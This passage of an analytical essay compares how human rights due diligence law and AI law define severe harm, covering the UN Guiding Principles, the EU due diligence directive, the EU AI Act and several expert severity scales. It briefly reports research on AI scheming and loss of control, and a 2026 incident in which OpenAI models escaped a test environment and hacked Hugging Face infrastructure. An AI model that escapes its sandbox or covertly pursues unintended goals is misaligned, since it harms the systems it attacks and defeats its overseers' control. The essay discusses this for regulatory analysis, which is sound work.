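Under the guide, money makes a harm remediable only if it can restore people to a situation equivalent to the one they had before. Irremediability therefore differs from duration, which ENMOD and Additional Protocol I measure. An employer that has underpaid its staff for ten years can remedy the lost wages by repaying most of what it owes, but payment probably can't remedy the destruction of a burial ground, even if a bulldozer did it in an afternoon.

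A harm can also become harder to remedy while a company waits. The guide gives the example of workers who lose their jobs unfairly. If the company takes too long to respond, they may have to move away to find other work, which makes it harder to give them their old jobs back.

### Ranking harms and cutting them off

Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with all its impacts at once should start with those "that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The commentary adds that severity here is relative to the other impacts the company has identified.

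A threshold excludes the harms below it, whereas a ranking keeps every harm and puts them in order. Under SB 53, a risk of seriously injuring exactly 50 people falls just outside the casualty test. In a ranking, it would come just below a similar risk to 51 people, and the company would deal with it next. The guide calls this "sequencing" and says that the company remains accountable for every impact.

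Ranking harms by severity doesn't show how bad any of them is. Unpaid overtime might be the worst problem at a small software firm and only the twentieth worst at a mining company. Both rankings could be correct, but the ranks alone would not show which company was more dangerous. For the same reason, a ranking cannot show when a harm is bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

The Guiding Principles use severity as a cut-off in one place. Under Principle 21, companies whose operations pose risks of severe impacts should report formally on how they address them. A company therefore has to decide whether any of its harms is severe in its own right. Comparing the harms with each other doesn't help, because one will always be the worst even if none is severe. The company has no figures to go by, only some clear cases in the guide, such as impacts on life and health or on the basic welfare of a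 whole community.

### Three harms at one company

Suppose a mining company finds three problems. An unstable wall in one pit could collapse and kill six workers. A planned pit would destroy the farmland and burial grounds of a community of 900 people. The company is also underpaying 40,000 workers by 10%. The UN texts contain no scoring system, so the scores out of ten below are invented.

| | Unstable wall | Loss of land | Underpayment |
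|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Scope | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Irremediability | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| **Worst criterion** | **10 (first)** | **9 (second)** | **8 (third)** |
| **Average** | **7.0 (second)** | **7.7 (first)** | **4.7 (third)** |
| Chance this year | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| **Worst criterion × chance** | **0.2 (third)** | **4.5 (second)** | **8.0 (first)** |

The wall ranks first if harms are ranked by their worst criterion, but it falls below the land if the scores are averaged, because so few workers are in danger. With averaging, the low score for scope offsets part of the score for death, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's rule that one criterion is enough.

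Ranking by the worst criterion fits that rule better, but it can produce ties. If the company were underpaying a million workers and scored scope at 10, the underpayment would tie with the fatal wall, and the company would have to use the other criteria to separate them. Any such ranking also assumes that an 8 for scope is as bad as an 8 for scale, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

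Multiplying by likelihood, as many risk assessments do, reverses the order completely. The guide rejects this approach for human rights. It says that severity must be the dominant factor and that a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact lower priority. The law on cross-border harm instead uses probability and magnitude together to set the threshold. But the guide sets no minimum probability. Taken literally, it would unreasonably put a one-in-a-billion risk of a fatal accident ahead of wages that the company is failing to pay today.

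Timing could change the order again. If the diggers are due on Monday, the second half of Principle 24 gives the company a strong reason to stop them immediately. The company could also close the unstable pit and begin repaying wages that week, since it needs a ranking only if it cannot do everything at the same time.

### The EU directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive entered into force on July 25, 2024, according to the European Commission. It requires companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their supply chains, and to prevent, end or repair it. A 2025 amendment postponed some of its dates, as A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* explains, and another in February 2026 changed much of its content.

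The current text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. The directive also covers non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU, regardless of headcount. Member states must pass their national laws by July 26, 2028, and apply them from July 26, 2029, so no court can yet have tested how a company ranked its harms under it.

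In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the European Union explains that the largest companies have the most resources and the most influence over their suppliers. It also cites a competitiveness report that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden".

The directive defines severity as the "scale, scope *or* irremediable character" of an impact, which removes the ambiguity of the UN's "and". It extends the criteria to environmental damage, and irremediability depends on whether people or nature can be restored within a reasonable period. Under a separate definition of "severe adverse impact", an impact can also qualify because of its nature, such as harm to life, health or liberty, so one person's wrongful imprisonment could be severe.

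The directive measures severity against people's situation before the harm, but it measures remediation against the situation they would have been in without the harm, much like the baseline condition in the Environmental Liability Directive. If a girl works in a factory from the age of eight to eleven, returning her to her earlier position would leave her with the education of an eight-year-old. The remedy should also make up, as far as possible, for the three years of school she missed.

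A company first carries out a "scoping exercise" to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, then investigates those areas in depth. If it can't address all the impacts it finds, Article 9 requires it to prioritise them by severity and likelihood. Once it has addressed the most severe and most likely impacts within a reasonable time, it must address the others.

Article 9 doesn't specify whether severity or likelihood counts for more. *Prioritisation Under the CSDDD*, by the public interest law organisation Frank Bold, interprets the article alongside the UN texts and OECD guidance and concludes that severity comes first for human rights. It cites the OECD's example of an unlikely natural disaster at a power plant, which may deserve priority over more frequent but milder harms because it could kill many people. This interpretation is sensible, but a company that multiplied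 severity by likelihood could argue that it had followed the article's wording.

The scoping exercise may be a bigger problem for rare disasters. Read literally, it is meant to find areas where harm is both likely and severe. A dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year might never receive an in-depth assessment, and the company would then have no reason to rank it.

The directive also sets two thresholds of its own. People who complain to a company are entitled to meet its representatives only if the complaint concerns a severe impact. National authorities must be able to take interim measures against an imminent risk of "severe and irreparable harm". Because the harm must be both severe and irreparable, this test could exclude even very widespread underpayment.

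The directive also covers less of what happens to a product after it is made than the Guiding Principles do. The UN guide gives the example of clinics that use medical scanners to identify female foetuses so that parents can abort them. Under the guide, this impact is linked to the product, and the company that supplied the scanners should use whatever influence it has. The directive covers business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, so it apparently would not cover the clinics.

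### France and Germany

France passed a due diligence law in 2017 and Germany in 2021. *Prioritisation under Value Chain Due Diligence* (Teixeira de Freitas, 2024) compares how these and other laws rank harms. The French law mentions prioritisation but doesn't specify at which stage it takes place or what criteria to use. The French parliament's papers cite the UN Guiding Principles as an inspiration, which is a good argument for using their criteria to fill the gap.

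Germany's law lists criteria for ranking harms beyond severity and likelihood. Teixeira de Freitas objects that factors such as a company's influence over a supplier should affect how the company responds to a harm, but not how high the harm ranks. Suppose a clothing company finds minor injuries in its own warehouse and forced labour at a cotton farm it has no contract with. The forced labour would come first under the UN criteria, but under the German list the company could argue that the injuries come first because it has more control over the warehouse.

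That argument may no longer hold under the EU directive. The 2026 amendments forbid member states to introduce duties that diverge from the directive's rules on identifying and ranking impacts, so Germany will probably have to drop the extra criteria. France and Germany may also narrow their existing laws to match the directive's smaller scope.

### When companies rank their own harms

A company that scores its own harms can change their ranking with a few optimistic assumptions. The mining company might decide that the villagers could farm equally well elsewhere, and cut the land's scores from 9 to 3 for irremediability and from 8 to 5 for scale. The land's worst score would then be 6, and it would fall from second place to last.

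Teixeira de Freitas cites evidence that companies give low priority to significant risks. This doesn't prove bad faith, since companies may lack information or find the risks hard to compare. Harms to people and to nature have no common unit. A company can measure the scope of child labour by the number of children, but for a poisoned wetland it might use the area or the number of species. Likelihood also matters less in ranking human rights harms than environmental ones, so even a company that wants to be fair may struggle to rank both in one list.

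The 2026 amendments give companies more to gain from ranking an impact low. Under the new Article 9(4), a company cannot be penalised merely for not having addressed a "less significant" impact. Frank Bold points out that a company can still be penalised if it sets its priorities incorrectly. National laws must set the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover.

Companies may never rank some harms. They must now base the scoping exercise only on "reasonably available" information, which favours harms that somebody has already documented. If several areas seem equally bad, a company may start with those that involve its direct business partners. Yet in one of the UN guide's examples, a supplier breaches its contract by passing embroidery on to children who work at home, where a retailer is least likely to notice them.

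Consultation is the main answer to self-serving scores. The villagers know whether the new land is as good as the old and what the graves mean to them, so they are well placed to challenge the company's assumptions. Principle 18 calls for direct consultation that allows for language and other barriers, or for consulting independent experts where that isn't possible. In 2024 Teixeira de Freitas found that none of the laws and proposals dealt specifically with consultation on priorities. The final directive requires companies to consult affected people when they identify, assess and prioritise impacts. Companies must also give written reasons if they refuse a request for information, and protect participants from retaliation. But the people consulted have no veto, and the company still decides which impacts to address first.

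Complaints can fill some of the gaps left by scoping. If a complaint is well founded, the directive treats the harm as one the company has identified, so the company must respond to it. But victims need to know which company to complain to, and children embroidering at home are unlikely to know.

Outside review is weaker. The Guiding Principles say only that independent verification can make a company's reporting more credible. The directive allows companies to use independent verifiers for their supply chains, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve its ranking. A national authority can examine the ranking later and, when deciding on a penalty, must consider how the company set its priorities. Anyone with objective reasons to suspect a breach can ask the authority to investigate.

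An authority could compare the rankings of several companies in one industry to help it spot any that had scored a familiar danger unusually low. It would also need a shared standard for good scoring. The European Commission must publish guidelines on identifying and prioritising impacts by July 26, 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) describes the group's submission to the Commission on the directive.

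Courts could provide another check, but the 2026 amendments removed member states' duty to make companies liable for damage caused by breaches. Victims must now rely on national liability rules, though they have a right to full compensation if a court finds the company liable. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that member states should create such liability anyway. This would let the villagers challenge the company's ranking in court without first persuading an authority to act, although the land might be lost before they could do so.

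## Severity criteria already used in AI law and risk assessment

Some AI laws and assessment methods already measure severity without relying on deaths or financial losses. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, counts a breach of certain duties to protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident" even if nobody is injured. The Council of Europe has a method for rating an AI system's potential effects on human rights. Researchers have also built severity scales that place the collapse of democratic institutions alongside mass casualties.

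Most of these tests are only guidance, but the EU's definitions bind companies. In 2026 the European Commission began questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

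- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This test is disjunctive, but its infrastructure outcome has two cumulative conditions, since the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Suppose a faulty AI system blacks out a country for two weeks before engineers restore the power. The disruption is plainly serious, but whether it is irreversible depends on how the word is read. Almost no blackout would qualify if the grid must stay broken, while almost every long one would if it is enough that the lost two weeks cannot be recovered.

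Among the outcomes that the EU AI Act counts as serious incidents, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations matters most for non-lethal catastrophes, but it has no severity threshold. EU law bans ethnic discrimination in employment, so on a literal reading a hiring system that rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity could cause a serious incident. A system that rejects a million people for the same reason would fall into the same category, because the Act has no higher one. The outcome also requires a breach of an existing legal duty to protect somebody's rights, so a slow loss of public trust in elections would not count by itself.

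The Act accounts for scope in a separate category, the "widespread infringement". The law firm Freshfields describes it as a cross-border breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests. The breach must affect people in at least two member states other than those where it began or where the company is based. A pattern of similar breaches by the same operator in at least three member states at once also qualifies. A lender whose model illegally turned down applicants with foreign surnames in Spain, Italy and Poland could meet this test without injuring anybody or destroying any property.

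Many of the Act's terms are undefined or vague, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify them. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the factors for property damage include the property's significance and whether the damage is permanent. For environmental harm, the guidance refers to existing EU directives, whose criteria include irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. AI law therefore already uses terms from environmental law, though so far only for environmental harm.

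The guidance covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting. The EU has since postponed some of its other rules for these systems, including a duty on certain users to assess the effect on fundamental rights, which now applies from December 2, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

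### Systemic risk and the code of practice

The Act has another severity test, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be tied to a model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The market impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

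Developers of AI models with systemic risks must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, as Foo explains in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

This part of the Act sets a numerical threshold for training but not for "significant". It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the amount in California's SB 53. Computing power therefore largely determines which companies have these duties, and adjectives such as "significant" matter when a company works out which risks to look for.

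A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation does not have to cause casualties. It covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which could undermine democratic processes.

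For other risks, the code lists factors including how fast the harm would arise, whether it would cascade, and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. However, each developer sets its own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains in detail who inside a company should own, monitor and check these risks, but it does not help decide how severe a risk has to be.

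Deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary with the type of harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the Commission's template for these reports.

| Outcome | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

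A company must report a disabled power grid sooner than a death. That makes sense if the deadlines reflect urgency, since an outage can spread while the company investigates. By the same reasoning, 15 days seems long for a breach of rights, because a discriminatory system may violate more people's rights every day it stays in use.

### The Council of Europe and the OECD

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires governments to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of the "severity and probability" of the effects. It sets no threshold for what counts as severe.

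In November 2024 the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for making these assessments using four criteria: scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three closely follow the UN Guiding Principles on business. A welfare agency that wanted to use a model to detect fraud would ask how badly a false accusation could hurt a family, how many families might face one, whether an apology and repayment could undo the harm, and how likely the errors were. The answers would help it choose safeguards, but no particular score would oblige it to abandon the model.

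HUDERIA is not binding, and governments may adapt it or use another method. The convention binds only those that ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

The EU is preparing a form for the rights assessments due from December 2027. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft until January 15, 2027. Once the form is final, the organisations concerned will have to use it and send the results to a regulator.

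*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the Act's definition with one from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, that is closer to the idea of a non-lethal catastrophe. The OECD defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This definition doesn't require deaths, but whether an incident meets it depends on who suffers the harm. A month-long failure of the benefits system might overwhelm a poor country but not a rich one.

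### A five-level scale for rights, democracy and privacy

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standard scales for grading AI harms, with bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths. Its examples are mostly countable harms. A lost election or a surveillance state is harder to place on the same scale.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

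The scale covers ten areas of harm. Four of them, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Physical harm | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | minor injuries at most | limited restrictions at most | slight irregularities at most | contained leak of basic data at most |
| Minor | severe injuries but no deaths | severe restrictions on thousands of people | election interference, widespread misinformation | identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
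| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | major violations affecting thousands | systematic voter suppression | data of up to 1 million people |
| Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | systematic violations affecting up to millions | authoritarian takeover | data of over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | abolition of rights, or a catastrophe across continents | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

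The model that wrongly removes four million people from a voter roll falls outside SB 53, but this scale covers the harm. It is probably "severe" for its effect on civil rights but only "substantial" as voter suppression, so the rating depends on which column an expert uses.

The levels are also hard to compare across columns. A leak of 1.1 million people's data is "severe", the same level as an event that kills hundreds of thousands. At the highest level, $100 billion in financial loss is ranked with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They tested the scale on six experts beforehand, but think that fixing it properly would require a separate study to agree on the levels.

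The severity levels mostly leave out duration. The environmental column distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage, but the rights column measures only how many people suffer and how badly. If a government suspended a million people's rights, the level would be the same whether the suspension lasted a month or twenty years. In the democracy column, only "lock-in" suggests permanence.

The experts used the scale to rank 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. The average estimate for the concentration of power in a few hands was 18%, falling to 11% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

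The 18% figure is an average across experts who may have pictured different outcomes, such as authoritarian lock-in or a $100 billion loss, so it should not be read as the probability of lasting dictatorship. The experts were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

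### Six levels that start from deaths

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, took a more arithmetical approach. They adapted a method that nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents happen and estimate their likelihood and damage. Their workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators has six levels of harm. These are some of the minimums:

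| Level | Deaths | Damage | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | large protests that disrupt the economy |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | serious riots in several cities |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | widespread rioting or martial law |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | severe destabilisation of several states |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | breakdown of government in dozens of countries |
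| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | widespread collapse of civilisation |

The death figures come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) and rounding. The first is 21, rounded to 20. Then 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700, and 714 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000. The steps grow from about 20-fold at the bottom to about 140-fold at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted widening steps because AI harms can cascade through society, but they chose the starting point simply because it gave levels of a practical size.

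They then converted deaths into other harms. At most levels, one death equals $10 million, so the $40 billion at level four is probably a misprint for $400 billion. One of their examples for that level involves $500 billion in losses. One death also equals roughly 300 people out of work for at least a year. Unusually for an AI scale, this unemployment measure combines the number of people with a minimum duration, much as a treaty might combine "widespread" with "long-lasting".

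The social column has no such arithmetic behind it. Its reference examples for level four include both the Iraq War and Brexit, which puts Brexit on the same level as events that kill at least 40,000 people. Many British voters would not call Brexit a harm. Ranking political events alongside deaths still requires someone to judge which events are bad and by how much.

The workbook combines severity with likelihood to give a risk level from 0 to 9. A 1 in 1,000 chance of level-four harm and a 1 in 100 million chance of level-six harm both score 6. Based on the minimum death count for each level, the first risk amounts to 40 expected deaths and the second to 5, so the table gives extra weight to the more severe harm in this comparison.

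*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives duration more prominence, plotting 12 scenarios for losing control of AI by severity and persistence. It uses economic impact as a proxy, which makes the scenarios easier to compare but hides harms that have no obvious price.

### How developers define severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial figure is more than a hundred times the one in SB 53. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI also considers whether a harm would be instantaneous or irremediable when deciding which dangers to track. Meta's framework of February 2025 uses adjectives instead, describing catastrophic outcomes as large-scale,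 devastating and potentially irreversible.

Google DeepMind deliberately left the threshold for severe harm open. In 2025 it published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but it did not define "severe harm". A separate DeepMind paper described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and called the exact threshold "the purview of society".

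Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that nobody can check a claim of safety without knowing which harms it covers. Their argument is stronger than DeepMind's reason for not stating a threshold. A company should not decide alone how much risk the public will bear, but DeepMind could have stated a provisional threshold and left governments free to change it.

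DeepMind's paper does set one limit, excluding any harm "that happens regularly", such as a fatal crash by a self-driving car. This limit is sensible for isolated accidents but awkward for non-lethal harm. Wrongful refusals of benefits also happen regularly, and if an AI system caused a million of them, a reader who considered each refusal separately would never find a severe harm.

The reviewers needed a replacement definition to continue their work, so they used a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale. Their definition again relies on numerical thresholds and a single-incident limit, which exclude many harms to rights and democracy.

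They didn't apply it consistently either. One of their examples of severe harm without skilled deception was a faulty trading program that cost Knight Capital about $460 million in 2012, less than half their financial threshold. Their other main example, the non-lethal CrowdStrike software failure of 2024, does qualify, but because of its estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

### Which tests bind, and which have reached real events

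The AI Act's duties on serious incidents and systemic risk bind the developers of the largest models. In July 2025, just before those duties began, only the EU and China required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The expert scales and the OECD's definition have no legal force. A developer's own framework is company policy, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary definition of severe harm may have legal consequences in California.

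The AI Act has come closest to being tested in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

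Commission officials said on July 31 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. These requests for information do not establish that any harm was "serious". They also concern hacking, so they do not test the fundamental-rights outcome.

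## Turning area, duration and pattern into measures of AI harm

Most criteria in older law can become measures of AI harm. Area becomes the number or share of people affected, and duration becomes the time until they get back what they lost. A law can count many acts with the same cause instead of a single incident. Severity can't be measured until somebody decides which interests the law should protect. The hardest problem is setting a baseline, because jobs, public trust and the supply of information were already changing before any particular model was released.

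Scholars have proposed borrowing from environmental law for AI since at least 2021, but they have mostly borrowed duties and procedures, not severity thresholds.

### What scholars have borrowed so far

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups and to society. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against people of colour, each victim suffers an individual harm, and together these make up a collective harm. Everyone else loses something too, because they live in a society that treats its citizens unequally. Smuha calls this societal harm, and also counts damage to democracy and the rule of law as societal harm.

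Like pollution, such harm often appears late and can build up from acts that are nearly harmless individually. Individuals are also poorly placed to guard against it, because they may not know about it, may find their own loss too small to be worth a lawsuit, or may have consented to the use of their data.

Smuha therefore suggested three mechanisms from environmental law: impact assessments open to public comment, an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and court review that people can use without having been personally harmed. These would help people discover societal harm, but they don't define how much is too much.

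*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on states' duty to regulate AI, applies the law on cross-border harm. It treats a state as responsible for failing to address a threat to life that arises on its territory and materialises in another country. This argument depends on the right to life, so it helps little with non-lethal harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI harms cross borders so routinely that liability rules confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate, and outlines a global compensation system. *Governing Hyperobjects* compares AI with global warming because of AI's scale in space and time, which helps explain why the effects of AI are hard to bound.

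*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a severity threshold. Based on a study of rules from health, finance, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, it sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Several of these can stand in for area, duration and pattern.

### Counting people instead of square kilometres

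ENMOD's negotiators could measure widespread damage on a map. A faulty benefits model leaves no such footprint, since its victims may live next door to people it served correctly. A law can count the victims instead, either as an absolute number or as a share of the population, but these measures can give opposite results. In this invented example, two countries use models that wrongly cut people off from benefits:

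| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 400,000 | 340 million |
| People cut off | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of population | 10% | 0.12% |
| More than 100,000 people? | no | yes |
| More than 5% of the population? | yes | no |

Both results are defensible. In the small country, one resident in ten has lost benefits, which could easily overwhelm its courts and charities. The large country can probably cope better, but ten times as many people there have lost their income.

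EU financial rules avoid choosing between a share and an absolute number by using both. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" computer incidents at banks and other financial firms. An incident meets its client test if it affects more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 of them. The share suits small firms. The Commission added the absolute number mainly for large firms, where less than 10% of clients can still be a great many people. The two limits are equal for a service with a million clients. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, describes a similar EU rule for cloud services, with limits of 5% of users or 1 million users, which are equal for a service with 20 million users.

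A threshold set as a share of a population also depends on which population is used. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls risks catastrophic once they affect about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 820 million people, and become more geographically widespread. An AI system could help strip all 450 million residents of the European Union of their rights and still fall well short of that number.

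At the other extreme, a model might take citizenship from 9,000 of the 10,000 members of a minority in the large country. That is 90% of the minority but less than 0.003% of the country's population. Judges in crimes against humanity cases handle this by first identifying the population under attack. A drafter could do the same, but the group must exist independently of the harm. Otherwise a complainant could define the group as "everyone this model rejected", and the share harmed would always be 100%.

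Another option is to count countries, as the EU AI Act does in its definition of a "widespread infringement" on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The definition sets no minimum number of people, so a lender that wronged a few hundred people in each of Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg could qualify, while a German lender that wronged two million people, all in Germany, would not. Counting countries is a poor way to measure the size of a harm, though it does show which governments need to cooperate.

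The number of institutions using a model may be more useful, especially before anything has gone wrong. A developer can't know how many patients a faulty update will harm, but it can often find out how many hospitals depend on the model. Gomez and colleagues count these downstream users when they assess how far a failure could spread.

### Time until people are restored

The ecocide panel's test of natural recovery is of little use for social harms. Fish can repopulate a river without help, but a person wrongly removed from a voter roll stays off it until somebody corrects the mistake. Measuring the time until restoration works better and also gives whoever caused the harm a reason to repair it quickly.

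Under the financial regulation, downtime continues until the service is back to its earlier level and the firm has provided everything it delayed. By that rule, a three-day failure at a benefits agency that left some claims unpaid for five months would count as five months. The regulation's limits, 24 hours for an incident and two hours of downtime for critical services, are far too short for a definition of catastrophe, but such a definition could use the same method of counting.

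Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages:

1. stopping the process that causes the harm;
2. regaining control of the system;
3. restoring the model and its data;
4. restoring society, including its institutions and public trust.

They expect an investigator can assess the first stage within hours but may need years for the last. They also treat each stage as a precondition for the next. That seems too strict for many social harms, because a government could abandon a broken model and still restore its voter roll from a backup.

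For each stage, they propose a number, D, for the fraction of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 for a fully reversible harm to 1 for a permanent one. If a government wrongly removes four million voters from the electoral roll and later restores 3.8 million, D is 0.05 for the roll. But D is 1 for the votes they could not cast in past elections. An official who looked only at the roll would wrongly conclude that the harm was almost entirely reversible.

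At the start of an incident, D is usually unknown. Gomez and colleagues would use the worst value consistent with the evidence and revise it later. They take this reasoning from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty makes it worth keeping options open when damage may be permanent. An agency can relax its response if a harm it treated as permanent proves reversible, but it may miss its only chance to act if it makes the opposite mistake.

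Full restoration is sometimes impractical. Environmental agencies distinguish "greenfield" restoration, which returns land to its state before contamination, from "brownfield" standards, which accept some contamination depending on how people will use the land. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea by letting authorities choose a "target state" and counting only the harm that remains once they reach it. This is realistic, but whoever chooses the target also decides how much harm the public must accept as normal.

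Some lasting harms may not be visible at first. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), the record of an expert meeting, raises this concern about systems that manipulate children, whose beliefs and emotions are still developing. A regulator can't measure how long someone takes to recover from a harm they haven't yet noticed.

### Which interests count

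"Severe" means little until a law specifies what must be harmed. The negotiators of ENMOD listed human life, resources and other assets. For AI, Gomez and colleagues adopt a scale used by Saeri and colleagues that covers ten areas of harm. They would call for an international response if harm in any one area reached "severe", the second-highest level. For discrimination, that level begins at "systemic oppression", and for infrastructure it includes a nationwide internet blackout.

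Gomez and colleagues chose a scale partly because legal categories are hard to apply quickly. An engineer investigating an incident can't easily tell whether it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". They recommend agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for these categories. But "systemic oppression" is hardly easier to recognise, so the scale needs measurable substitutes too.

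A law could instead grade how badly a harm affects each person's life. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three grades: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A non-lethal harm can count as crushing if it permanently and drastically reduces someone's quality of life. But this approach undervalues civic rights. Most people who lose the vote can carry on with their jobs and family lives, so the loss would count as endurable even if it happened to the whole country. It seems better to list the vote as a protected interest and ask whether people have lost it.

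The same act can also hurt some people more than others. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the severity level when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable, which existing scales don't do.

Harm to an institution needs to be assessed separately from harm to individuals. If a model slightly misleads 200,000 voters and changes the result of an election, no single voter has suffered much. A test that required severe harm to each person would miss the harm to the election, however many people it counted. Smuha suggests breaking an abstract interest such as the rule of law into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project does in its index of countries. An index can show that a country's courts have become less independent, but it would rarely show that a particular model was responsible.

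### Many acts with one cause

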